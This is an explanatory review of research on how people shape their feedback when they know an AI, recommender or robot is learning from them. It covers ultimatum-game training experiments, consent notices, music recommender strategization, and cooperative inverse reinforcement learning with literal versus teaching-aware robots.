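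In three experiments, participants rejected unfair offers while training an AI. Some were training an AI that would answer their own proposals, and others were training one that would answer other people's. Someone in the first group who only wanted to earn as much as possible would do better in both sessions by accepting every offer, including offers of $1. They would collect the money now, and if the AI learned to do the same, they could later offer it $1 and keep $9. If they rejected everything below $4, they would lose money now and might later face an AI that made them give up $4.

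The researchers conclude that people rely more on intuition (following social norms) than on deliberation (working out what will earn the most) when they train an AI. Some earlier research supports dividing the answers this way. *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* links accepting unfair offers to a tendency to reflect before answering, and cites evidence that people in a bad mood reject more offers.

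The 2025 experiments show that participants didn't simply maximise their earnings, but that doesn't mean they didn't think carefully. Someone can think carefully and still want AI systems to refuse unfair deals. Giving some participants only a few seconds to answer would be a more direct test.

The result also affects how a learner should model teaching feedback. In 2023, Treiman and colleagues expected people to adapt their answers to whatever they heard about the AI's learning. If people did this to earn more, a learner could predict their answers by working out which ones would earn them more. The 2025 participants don't fit that model. A simpler model, in which people raise their acceptance threshold when they know about the training, fits both this result and the refusals from people who would never encounter the AI they trained.

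### Consent, awareness and reading the small print

Outside the laboratory, people usually find out from a consent notice that a system learns from them, and many don't read the notice. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) separated three ways such a notice might change the answers a system receives. People who consent may differ from those who refuse. Knowing that training takes place may change people's answers, or their answers may change only if they read about how the training works.

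The first of two experiments varied whether participants could opt into the training and whether they could read how their answers would train an AI for future participants. Most people opted in, and most of them didn't read the information. Those who opted in without reading it answered much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers.

The second experiment compared short notices with detailed ones. People spent about as long on each, and their answers changed by similar amounts, so making a notice longer may have little effect on the data.

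This seems to conflict with the earlier experiments, where people who were told about the training became stricter on average. But those participants learned about it in their instructions, and in the 2023 experiments they also saw a reminder with every offer. Someone who has clicked "I agree" may know about the training but not think about it when an offer appears. For a learner, whether people have the training in mind when they answer probably matters more than whether they were told about it.

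Reading may not have caused the whole difference, because participants chose whether to read. People who read notices may also be more likely to refuse bad deals. Suppose that 20% of participants read the notice, and that even without reading it they would have rejected 20 percentage points more of the unfair offers than the others. The non-readers would then reject only four points fewer than an unaware group with the same mix of both types. Such a small gap would be easy to miss, so the similarity between non-readers and unaware people doesn't rule this explanation out. Comparing everyone who had the option to read with everyone who didn't have it would be a fairer test.

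Consent might matter more when people have more to lose. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* studies how people respond when their creative works may become training data, and Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* discusses whether they might share less work online. A system would then have no data from some of the people who object most.

People seem to value disclosure, even if they rarely read it. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), participants offered more than they should have for labels that disclosed privacy risks. Yet the threat of a data leak didn't change how they later bargained with algorithms, so information about what happens to people's data doesn't always change their answers. Unlike training an AI, though, a possible leak doesn't give people anything to teach through their answers.

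### Other explanations for the rejections

Participants may have rejected unfair offers because they felt watched. In the 2023 experiments, only the people training the AI saw a picture of a webcam, which could easily have made them feel this way. The researchers later removed the picture, and GovTech reports that people still gave up money to make the AI fairer. *Does eye-tracking have an effect on economic behavior?* found no difference in how often responders accepted offers with and without a device tracking their eyes. Refusing an offer also doesn't obviously make a person look good, since it leaves both players with nothing.

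Participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted to see, which is harder to rule out. The words "Offer used to train AI" are a strong hint that the training should matter. Participants didn't see the instructions given to the other groups, which would have made the exact hypothesis harder to guess. They saw both human and AI proposers, an equally obvious comparison, and didn't respond to the two differently. This is some evidence against guessing, but the reminders were about training, not the partner. People who opted in without reading the notice also had a hint and didn't become stricter, but those who read it had a stronger hint.

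WashU reports that the researchers didn't ask people about their motives, and quotes Kool as saying that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences". A control group that saw "Offer recorded for research" in every round could have helped, because any remaining difference would then be due to the training and not to the reminder.

Reacting to an AI partner, instead of to the training, can't explain the difference between the groups in the 2023 experiments, because every group received half of its offers from an AI. People also accepted offers from AI and human proposers at similar rates.

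Other researchers have found that the partner matters, but they disagree about which partner's offers people accept more often. In *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), 626 people each received one offer of 10 cents out of a dollar, in a single round so that they could not train the proposer. When the proposer was supposedly an AI, 49.2% accepted, compared with 37.5% when it was supposedly a human. Participants saw the AI as more driven by reason, which may have encouraged them to think about the money. This effect is opposite to that of training, so it would make the training effect look smaller.

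*For Me or Against Me?* is consistent with this, since its participants found unfavourable decisions fairer, and accepted them more readily, when an AI had made them. But *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* found that people more often made choices that lowered payoffs when their partner was an AI than when it was a human, in all five games it tested, including the ultimatum game. And in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), people thought it more appropriate to reject an offer from a language model than the same offer from a human. How people treat an AI proposer may depend on how researchers present it. Treiman and colleagues showed the human partner only as an outline of a person, which may be why their participants treated human and AI partners alike.

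### What a learner would infer about the threshold

If the shift is real, a learner that ignores it will overestimate how much money people insist on for themselves. The 2023 paper shows the acceptance rates for each offer as a graph, but it also reports a logistic model like the one for the drinks, which gives a rough idea of the size of the error.

In the second experiment, the curve for people who didn't know about the training had a steepness of 2.03 per dollar. For people training an AI they would meet, the curve was 0.25 steeper and the log-odds of accepting (the logarithm of the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no) were 1.69 lower. To turn these numbers into thresholds, we can assume that the gap of 1.69 applies at $3.50, the middle of the range, and that a typical unaware person has a threshold of $2.50. The first assumption fits the published pattern, in which the groups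 still differ at $4 but not above it, while the second is only for illustration.

At $3.50, the unaware person's log-odds are 2.03 × (3.50 − 2.50) = 2.03, and the aware person's are 2.03 − 1.69 = 0.34. With a steepness of 2.28, the aware person's log-odds reach zero at 3.50 − 0.34 / 2.28 = $3.35, so awareness raises the threshold by about 85 cents. If the unaware threshold were $2 or $3, the increase would still be between 80 and 90 cents.

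| Offer out of $10 | Chance of a yes, unaware | Chance of a yes, aware |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 5% | Under 1% |
| $2 | 27% | 4% |
| $3 | 73% | 31% |
| $4 | 95% | 81% |
| $5 | 99% | 98% |

These are the chances for one typical person. The rates for a whole group rise more gradually, because some people accept almost any offer and others reject anything less than half.

Suppose someone rejects $3 and accepts $4, and a learner estimates the lowest offer that person would accept if no AI were learning from them. The learner starts with four equally likely values for this threshold and applies Bayes' rule. One version of the learner assumes the person didn't know an AI was learning from them, and the other assumes that knowing this raised their threshold by 85 cents.

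| Threshold without any training | If the learner assumes the person was unaware | If it assumes the person was aware |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 4% | 17% |
| $2.50 | 23% | 52% |
| $3.50 | 49% | 27% |
| $4.50 | 23% | 4% |

The most likely threshold drops from $3.50 to $2.50. More answers wouldn't correct a learner that wrongly assumed the person was unaware.

The mistake carries over to the reasons behind the threshold. In a well-known model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, a responder who gets less than the proposer values an offer of x dollars at

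x − α × ((10 − x) − x)

The part in brackets is how far the responder falls behind the proposer, and α is how much the responder minds this. The threshold is the offer at which this value is zero. A threshold of $2.50 corresponds to an α of 0.5, and one of $3.35 to an α of about 1. A learner would conclude from the aware answers that the person minds unequal splits about twice as much.

If some people read the notice and others don't, neither version of the learner is right for everyone. Inferring awareness from the answers, as I-SABL inferred the trainer's strategy, would work poorly because a strict person who is unaware and an easy-going person who is aware can give almost the same answers. Recording whether each person opened the notice would be easier, but it would miss people who had trained an AI a few days earlier.

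### Which answers show the real goal?

The calculation treats the answers from people who don't know they are training an AI as correct, and adjusts the answers from people who do. Treiman and colleagues mostly take this view. In the 2024 paper, they describe the shift in answers as a problem for systems that aim to learn "unbiased representations of human preferences", and they describe the habits it may create as departures from how people would normally act.

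In the GovTech article, Treiman gives the example of people who know they are training a self-driving car. They might drive especially carefully, and the car would learn to stop at every yellow light. In St. Louis, where drivers often go through short yellow lights, stopping at every one could be more dangerous than driving as local drivers do.

There is also a good case for the answers people gave when they knew they were training the AI. These answers are about what the AI should do, which is what the system is trying to learn, and people gave up money to give them, although only a few cents. What someone will put up with also isn't the same as what they want, since a responder may take $2 because it is better than nothing without wanting more offers of $2.

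What the learner does with the answers also matters. With the chances in the table above, a proposer program built to keep as much money as possible would offer $4 after learning from unaware people, because it would keep $6 about 95% of the time. Aware people are stricter, so after learning from them the program would earn as much on average by offering $5 as by offering $4. The unaware answers predict more accurately what people will accept when they aren't thinking about training, and the program could use this to offer them less.

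If people were deliberately teaching, a learner could in principle get both kinds of information from the same answer. Write F(yes) and F(no) for how much the person values what they expect the AI to do after each answer. Someone who takes this into account accepts an offer if

V + F(yes) ≥ τ + F(no)

where V is the value of the offer and τ is the threshold without any learning. The threshold therefore rises by F(no) − F(yes), which the learner could subtract to find τ. The difference would also show how much the person cares about the AI's later behaviour. But F depends on how the person thinks the AI learns, and the 2023 participants didn't know whether it would learn to make fair offers, to maximise its own earnings or to minimise theirs.

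The later experiments also suggest that many people don't make this calculation. They stayed strict even when nobody would meet the AI, when they knew the training had ended, and when accepting would have earned them more. This weakens the case for treating answers from people who knew about the training as considered instructions to the AI. It doesn't make answers from people who didn't know a better guide to what the AI should do, since someone deciding whether to take $2 for themselves has no reason to think about that.

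For most systems, answers from people who don't know they are training an AI seem better for predicting what people will tolerate. Answers from people who do know are better evidence, though imperfect, of what they want the system to aim for. A self-driving car needs both kinds, because it has to anticipate drivers who run yellow lights and also decide whether to run them itself.

With a drink-making robot, the same goal can even lead to both kinds of answer. The person who wants milky tea with sugar can truthfully accept an unsweetened cup for today but reject it as the way to make tea from now on. A single accept-or-reject button combines the two decisions, but a robot could ask about them separately.

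## Listeners who change their likes when told what the recommender learns from

The people who trained an AI in the ultimatum game knew that it would learn from their answers, but not how. People who use music and video apps often have theories about how the apps learn. They may think that liking a song brings more songs by the same artist, or that watching a video to the end brings more of the same kind. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether such beliefs change people's answers. They built a music player and varied what they told listeners about how the system learned, and whether listeners would get recommendations from it afterwards. Both changes affected how people responded to the songs.

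Each song is a proposal, and the listener answers with a like, a dislike, a skip or nothing. A song, like an offer of money, is much simpler than a plan, and a dislike doesn't mean the system failed at a task.

### This song and the next twenty

In the model behind the experiment, a naive listener gives whichever answer suits them best now. A strategic listener also thinks about the songs that will follow:

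total value = U(song, answer) + F(answer, belief)

U is the value the listener gets from the current song, and F, as in the ultimatum game, is the value they expect to get later, given how they believe the system learns. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) sums two similar terms, one for the period when a system is learning a new user's tastes and one for its later recommendations.

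Suppose someone who mostly wants jazz hears a country song they love. Listening to it is worth 3 points to them, and pressing like is worth another half a point because they enjoy showing that they love it. Later jazz songs will be worth 2 points each, and other country songs will be worth nothing. The listener believes that if the system detects an interest in this song, it will replace 4 of the next 20 jazz songs with country, which would reduce the total value of those 20 songs from 40 points to 32.

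| What the listener does | If they think the system learns from likes | If they think it learns from listening time |
|---|---|---|
| Listens and presses like | 3.5 + 32 = 35.5 | 3.5 + 32 = 35.5 |
| Listens without pressing like | 3 + 40 = **43** | 3 + 32 = 35 |
| Skips without pressing like | 0 + 40 = 40 | 0 + 40 = 40 |
| Presses like, then skips | 0.5 + 32 = 32.5 | 0.5 + 40 = **40.5** |

A naive listener would listen to the song and press like, because only the first number in each sum matters to them. A strategic listener who thinks the recommender learns from likes listens to the song but doesn't press like. If they think it learns from listening time, they press like and then skip the song, even though they love it. The listener's taste is the same in both columns, but the like and the listening time are both reversed from one column to the other.

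A naive listener's answers don't depend on what the listener believes about the system or on whether recommendations will follow. Cen and colleagues therefore varied these two factors separately and checked whether the answers changed.

### Six groups of listeners

They recruited 750 people online and analysed 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each person listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random from hits in 16 genres, regardless of the listener's answers. This avoids a problem with the Tetris experiment, where each trainer's feedback changed what that trainer saw next.

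The researchers told some participants that the study was a test of a music discovery algorithm that would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end. They told the others that the study's aim was to learn what music people like in general. Both groups knew that the researchers would learn from their behaviour, but only the first could expect better songs in return.

In the first session, the researchers asked everyone to use the player as they would use Spotify or Pandora. Before the second, one group learned that the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and another that it would pay more attention to how long they spent on each song. A third group heard nothing new.

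The table shows average effects on the second session. The first two columns compare people with the group that heard nothing new, and the last column compares people who expected recommendations with those who didn't.

| Measure | Told that likes count | Told that listening time counts | Expecting recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes | 2.9 more | 3.0 fewer | 3.6 more |
| Skips within five seconds | No clear change | No clear change | 3.0 more |
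| Other clicks on the player | No clear change | No clear change | 6.9 more |
| Average time per song | No clear change | No clear change | Roughly a fifth to a quarter shorter |
| Variation in time between songs | Possibly less | Possibly more | Less |

### The effect of information

People who thought likes counted rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought listening time counted. The information also affected how many people rated one song or none: 4% of those who thought likes counted, 15% of those who were told nothing new, and 23% of those who thought listening time counted.

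The last figure is the most interesting because the instructions about listening time didn't mention likes, so these people seem to have concluded for themselves that the buttons mattered less. If they were using listening time as a signal instead, they should have spent longer on songs they wanted more of and less on the rest. Their listening times did vary somewhat more, but the change fell just short of statistical significance. The evidence that people relied less on the buttons is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they signaled with listening time instead.

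In the ultimatum-game results, knowing about the learning seemed to make people stricter. The listeners all knew about some kind of learning, and a sentence about *how* the system learned was enough to change their answers.

### The effect of incentives

People who expected recommendations gave about 40% more likes and dislikes than those who didn't. Cen and colleagues suggest that these listeners were training the algorithm, moving quickly through the songs to rate more of them.

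Much of the increase comes from hearing more songs. The published regression coefficients imply that people rated about 54% of the songs they heard if they expected recommendations and about 50% if they didn't, a gap that could easily be due to chance. They also imply that the information groups rated 65% of songs when told that likes counted, 51% when told nothing new and 39% when told that listening time counted. So information clearly changed how likely people were to rate a given song, while incentives may have changed mainly how many songs they heard. This makes the result easier to reconcile with the Tetris experiment, which counted feedback over a fixed number of moves and found no clear effect of knowing about the learning.

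The speed may also have a less strategic explanation. Someone helping to find out what people like in general might feel they should give each song a fair hearing, while someone looking for new music for themselves has no reason to sit through a song they dislike.

The main analysis adds likes and dislikes together, so it can't show whether anybody's acceptance threshold moved. It also doesn't show people withholding likes from songs they enjoy, as in the jazz example. The data could help determine whether thresholds moved, since many people heard the same songs. If people who expected recommendations liked a given song less often than the others did, that would suggest a stricter threshold.

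### Did the instructions prompt the strategy?

Telling people that an algorithm uses their likes is close to asking for likes. Some participants might have pressed the buttons more just to be helpful, without thinking about future songs.

Cen and colleagues reply that people also changed behaviour the instructions hadn't mentioned. Those who heard about listening time gave fewer likes, and those who expected recommendations clicked more on the rest of the player. Expecting recommendations also added 5.6 quick skips for people under 35 but only 1.3 for older people. Cen and colleagues think the age groups wouldn't have differed in this way if participants had merely been obliging the researchers.

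The drop in likes is good evidence that people were reasoning about the algorithm and not just following a hint. But a participant who wanted to help the researchers could reason the same way and give whichever signal the researchers said they needed. The age difference is weaker evidence, since younger and older people might try to help in different ways.

If participants were trying to improve their own future songs, the information should have mattered more to those who would get recommendations. This is a better test of the motive, and Cen and colleagues found no clear sign of such a difference. People who would get no recommendations adjusted their likes about as much as the others, although the estimates are too imprecise to exclude a moderate difference. Cen and colleagues suspect that participants brought habits from real platforms. A wish to be helpful would explain the result equally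 well, and so would the tendency, seen in the ultimatum game, to train an AI even when one will never encounter it.

One result does fit self-interest. Expecting recommendations added 4.7 ratings for people who used music services more than once a week and 1.5 for those who used them less. Frequent users presumably care more about getting good songs, but they also have more practice at steering a recommender, so habit could again be the reason.

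The motive may not matter much to a designer, because users who are told what an app learns from will probably use that signal more, whether to help the app or themselves. The objection matters more for apps that tell their users nothing, because the experiment can't show what people do when they have to guess what the app learns from.

### What people say they do on real platforms

The researchers also asked participants whether they ever tried to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it. ChatGPT sorted the written answers, counting an answer as a yes only if the person expected an effect on later recommendations and changed their behaviour because of it. On average, 47% of the answers were a clear yes, 28% a no and 25% unclear.

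The 47% figure is rough. ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share of yes answers had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across sessions. The question also gave two examples, liking a song to get similar ones and avoiding an advertisement, and people answered it just after an experiment on the same behavior. The figure doesn't measure how often people do these things or whether they work.

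Still, many of the answers went well beyond the examples. One person sometimes left the room while something they disliked was playing, so that the algorithm wouldn't pigeonhole them. Others kept several YouTube accounts. Some, as in the jazz example, withheld likes from songs they enjoyed because they didn't want a feed full of similar ones. Others did the reverse during the experiment itself. One hated a song by the punk band Blink-182 but gave it a thumbs-up, hoping for more punk. Nothing in the instructions suggested liking a song you hate, so these answers are a better reply to the objection than the percentage.

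Self-reports can also miss changes in behaviour. Participants who said they had not changed how they used the player between sessions still gave more ratings when likes counted and fewer when listening time counted. People may adapt to a system without noticing, or without thinking of the change as a strategy.

Other surveys give similar proportions. Nearly 60% of the TikTok users whom Haupt and colleagues surveyed said they deliberately shaped their feeds. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, had people choose from fixed answers instead of answering an open question. About 53% of TikTok users and 54% of Netflix users said they gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to change what the platform showed them. In response to unwanted content, 51% of TikTok users and 31% of Netflix users said they scrolled past it faster than they otherwise would or changed how they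 treated other content.

Peng and colleagues also asked language models to answer as each of these people would, given a long record of the person's earlier answers. These simulated users reported using the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons strategically far more often than the real people did, 78% of the time for TikTok and over 99% for Netflix. A designer who tested a learner on such simulated users would prepare it for much more strategic behavior than real people report.

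*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) reports a survey of 100 users, 32 of whom had interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. A like given for this reason may show nothing about what the person wants to see.

### Evidence from real feeds

Nobody seems to have repeated the music experiment or run a similar one on a real platform, but interviews suggest why people become careful with their feedback. A participant in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) liked one post about a conspiracy theory and was then shown many more. Another person, in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), finished one long video and had to mark related posts "Not interested" several times to undo the effect. People adapt their behavior to the signals they think a system uses, whether or not it uses them. The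 same study, for example, includes an account of someone talking loudly about certain topics so that the app would overhear.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, used accounts they controlled to test which signals change a TikTok feed, and found that both deliberate signals and ordinary viewing do. Marking a video "Not interested" was the most effective deliberate signal for removing a topic, but the option is hard to find, and the topic often dominated the feed again once the accounts stopped signalling disinterest. A user who learns this has good reason to keep rejecting videos they would enjoy occasionally.

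A field experiment on a short-video platform shows how a recommender can treat a temporary change in behaviour as a lasting taste. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports that a temporary campaign meant to do social good changed what users watched. The recommender learned from their new viewing and altered their feeds, and the change in how much they used the platform outlasted the campaign. The experiment didn't vary what users knew about the learning, but a recommender could presumably learn from users' attempts to steer it in the same way.

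### What a missing like means

A listener's beliefs about what the recommender learns from affect what a missing like means, as well as how many likes they give. Suppose a listener enjoys half of all songs and never presses like on one they don't enjoy. They press like on 80% of the songs they enjoy if they think the recommender learns from likes, but only 40% if they think it learns from listening time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that they enjoyed a song they didn't like-press is 17% in the first case and 38% in the second. A learner like I-SABL, which inferred what a dog trainer's silence meant, could estimate this difference, but it would have to start again whenever the listener's beliefs about the system changed.

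*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) gives the example of a film service that recognises only three kinds of user: those who watch horror, those who watch comedy and those who watch anything. A horror fan who also clicks on the few comedies they enjoy is put in the last group, and half their feed becomes comedy. If the fan ignores those comedies, the feed is almost all horror. The service benefits too, because the fan clicks on more of what it recommends. But its data now wrongly suggests that the fan has no interest in comedy. If the service changes its algorithm, the fan may start clicking on comedies again, so the old data may no longer predict the fan's behaviour.

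Accept-or-reject answers to real proposals can change in the same way. The same paper describes Uber drivers who cancel low-paying rides they would normally take, because they have learned that the company's algorithm doesn't penalise them for it. A system that treated these cancellations as the drivers' true preferences would overestimate the fare they need. This example is closer to feedback on plans than song ratings are.

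Switching to a signal people don't know about would help only until they found out. Someone who discovers that the drink-making robot now learns from whether the cup comes back empty may say yes to be polite and pour half the tea away.

Haupt and colleagues propose an incognito mode, in which people could watch something without changing their recommendations. Many participants in the music study already used private browsing for this. An incognito mode would remove F from the listener's decision, so people could choose what they enjoyed, but the system would have promised not to learn from those choices.

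## Whether a robot should assume that people are teaching it

The listeners who withheld likes from songs they enjoyed expected the recommender to take every like at face value. A designer could instead build a system that assumes people choose their answers to teach it. It would learn more from people who do this, but it could badly misread people who just say what they think.

### A game in which teaching pays

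*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explains why people might teach. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goal from their behaviour, assuming they are simply doing the task well. But making coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor way to teach it to make coffee. A good teacher would also show the robot where the spare coffee is and what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hotplate.

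Their alternative is a game for two players, a person and a robot. Both get the same payoff, which depends on the person's goal. Only the person knows the goal, although both know how likely each possible goal was beforehand. The person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, because doing so raises their shared payoff, even though the rules don't require either.

In one example, the person makes two office supplies, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person who considered only their own turn would make two staples. A robot that took this at face value would make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers that they value both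 about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's. Making one of each is the better choice whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a map with several valuable areas. An expert who only wanted a high score went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the others. A teacher visited more than one area. Over 500 randomly drawn goals, the robot did significantly better after the teacher's demonstrations than after the expert's. The teaching worked best when the robot expected the person to make some mistakes. If it expected perfect behaviour, it expected the same route for many different goals, so the teacher could not show it which goal was right.

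Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach, but the robots in these examples still took people's behaviour at face value. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) argues that the robot itself should expect the teaching, much as a listener works out why a speaker chose certain words. It calls such a robot "pragmatic". Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) solved larger versions of the game in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the best strategies, the person taught, the robot interpreted the behaviour as teaching, and the person got more of what they wanted.

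These solutions describe the best two players could do if they agreed on their strategies in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it "clearly infeasible" to program a person to follow such a strategy, so experiments are needed to find out whether real people teach this way.

### How people behave when they teach

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compared people doing a task with people showing someone else how to do it. In the first experiment, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. Others earned one if a partner watching their moves could work out which goal was right. For two of the goals, one route made the destination clear earlier than another. People who were showing took the clearer route in 1.8 of three attempts on average, compared with 1.1 for those just doing the task.

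In the second experiment, orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or take away two points, which gave eight possible goals. White tiles were always safe. People doing the task took efficient routes to the finish, while people demonstrating it went out of their way to walk on the safe colours and sometimes looped back over them. The demonstrators revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for people doing the task. The detours didn't reduce the demonstrators' scores, so this experiment is weaker evidence than the ultimatum game that people will accept a loss to teach.

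A standard learning program that assumed people were only doing the task still learned the goal better when they were trying to show it. A robot can therefore benefit from teaching without expecting it. But the people in this experiment thought they were teaching another person, who might well have recognised their loops as a hint.

A later study, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), is closer to accept-or-reject feedback. The researchers tested whether people use treats and scolding as incentives or as messages. Participants trained a cartoon dog to follow a path around a garden to the house. Rewarding every correct step works well if the dog takes a treat to mean "that was right". It is a mistake if the dog only wants treats, because the dog can walk back and forth along the path collecting them and never go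 inside.

In the first experiment, 39 people judged 24 separate moves. Thirty-six of them gave feedback that contained at least one loop a dog could repeat for a net gain in reward, even by their own estimates of how much a dog would mind a scolding or enjoy a treat. In a later experiment, 180 people trained dogs that learned in different ways, and could teach the whole task to dogs that treated feedback as a message. Dogs that tried to maximize reward mostly stayed on the path but didn't reliably go into the house, and people didn't reduce the rewards these dogs were exploiting.

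People can adapt if the problem is obvious enough. In an earlier thesis, *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback*, Ho (2015) used dogs that never made random moves. Trainers who eventually got a treat-seeking dog to complete the task had cut the rewards for the earlier steps, and several said they had realised the dog was after treats.

These results show that people expect a learner to understand what their feedback means, but they don't show that people give strategic answers. Someone who praises every correct step is judging each one honestly, and a literal learner can use those judgments directly. Only 15 of the 39 people clearly followed that pattern. Another 16 rewarded almost any step that stayed on the path, even one in the wrong direction. Everyone knew they were training the dog, so the study can't show how they would have judged the same steps if they hadn't been training it.

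### Four pairings of person and robot

If some people teach and others don't, a designer has to choose which to expect. Milli and Dragan compare the two possible mistakes. Their analysis has two kinds of person and two kinds of robot:

- A literal person pursues the goal without thinking about what the robot will learn.
- A literal robot assumes that the person is literal, and responds as well as possible to such a person.
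- A teaching person chooses behaviour that helps a *literal* robot learn.
- A teaching-aware robot assumes that the person is teaching, and responds as well as possible to such a person.

Write U(person, robot) for the payoff that the two share. The proof has three steps.

1. U(teaching, teaching-aware) ≥ U(teaching, literal), because the teaching-aware robot is the best partner for a teaching person.
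2. U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal), because a teaching person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person would.
3. U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, teaching-aware), because the literal robot is the best partner for a literal person.

The second and third steps together give U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(literal, teaching-aware). So taking a teacher literally is never worse than treating a literal person as a teacher. This holds for any task in which the person and the robot share a payoff. The teacher can be imperfect, but must do at least as well with the literal robot as a literal person would.

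The reason is clearer in the grass example if the robot can also ask whether crossing is allowed. Suppose the robot gains 6 points for crossing the grass if it is allowed and loses 6 if it isn't, gets 0 for staying on the pavement, and loses 1 for asking first. After seeing the person stay on the pavement, a literal robot still thinks there is a one-in-three chance that grass is allowed, so asking is its best option. A teaching-aware robot is certain that grass is forbidden, so it doesn't ask.

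| Person | Robot | Payoff if grass is allowed | Payoff if it is forbidden | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Teaching-aware | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Teaching | Literal | 6 | −1 | 2.5 |
| Literal | Literal | 5.5 | −1 | 2.25 |
| Literal | Teaching-aware | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

The literal robot asks an unnecessary question when the person is teaching, while the teaching-aware robot is certain when it shouldn't be if the person is literal, and so misses half of its chances to use the grass.

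This makes the literal robot safer, because its worst case is better than the teaching-aware robot's. But the teaching-aware robot has a better best case, and with the payoffs above, it does better on average if more than 60% of people teach. The proof doesn't establish what percentage of people actually do.

### What happened with real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment. Each robot watched a person's route and guessed which of the eight goals was correct. As the proof predicts, the teaching-aware robot did significantly worse with people who were doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were showing it.

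Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better with people who were trying to teach. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the teaching-aware robot should have had a clear advantage with these people. It did have one when Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers. So the real teachers must have behaved differently from the robot's model of teaching, even though that model came from cognitive science and its settings had been chosen to match these same demonstrations.

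One possible reason is that some of the "teachers" weren't teaching. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people who were doing the task, but the teaching model better described only 70.0% of those who were showing it. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which only 70% taught, the teaching-aware robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

People might also take some steps to teach and others just to get to the finish. An equal mixture of the two models fitted the demonstrations much better than either model alone, and even a mixture with 1% of one and 99% of the other was far better than a pure model. Presumably this is because people sometimes took steps to which a pure model gives almost no probability, and a robot using that model can draw a very wrong conclusion from such a step.

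But the mixtures explain only part of the result. In the simulations, a teaching-aware robot with 90% accuracy still did better than the literal one. Milli and Dragan conclude that people must also differ from the model in other ways, which nobody has identified, and that these differences harm the literal robot's performance less. The audience may be one of these differences. The teaching model assumes that people are addressing a learner who takes everything literally, but the participants thought that another person would be watching.

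A more accurate model of people doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When Milli and Dragan gave the teaching-aware robot the mixture model, it did no better. They prove with a small made-up data set that a model can be better at predicting behaviour from goals and yet worse at inferring goals from behaviour. Put in terms of directions, three people with goal A go left, left and straight on, while two of the six people with goal B go straight on and the other four go right. One model matches these frequencies exactly. Since a third of each group goes straight on, doing so is no evidence for either goal under this model. A second model wrongly has two-thirds of people with goal B going straight on. It makes the whole data set four times less likely, but it correctly implies that someone going straight on probably has goal B.

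The second model does better here only because two errors cancel out. Both models assume the goals are equally common, but B is twice as common in the data. The example therefore shows that better prediction can mean worse inference, but it doesn't explain what went wrong with the tiles.

Milli and Dragan suggest helping people teach instead of making robots that expect more from them. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) offers some support for this, since guidance significantly improved both people's teaching and what the robot learned.

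### When a literal robot won't listen

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) defend teaching-aware robots on different grounds in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. They argue that these robots give people more control, because a literal robot can be so sure of the wrong goal that nothing the person does will correct it.

In their example, a person and a robot take turns building a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and it is the person's turn. The person may want an L, which needs one more block on top and one at the side, in either order, or a second shape, which needs the next block at the side. Suppose they want the second shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 25%.

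The person puts a block at the side. A literal robot reasons that someone who wanted the second shape would certainly do this, while someone who wanted an L would do it half the time. If b is the probability it gave the second shape before the move, Bayes' rule gives

P(second shape | side) = 2b / (1 + b)

With b at 25%, this is 40%. The robot still rates an L as more likely, so it puts the last block on top and finishes the wrong shape. If the person had put the block on top instead, the robot would only have given an L a higher probability. Whenever b is below one-third, neither move gets the person the shape they want.

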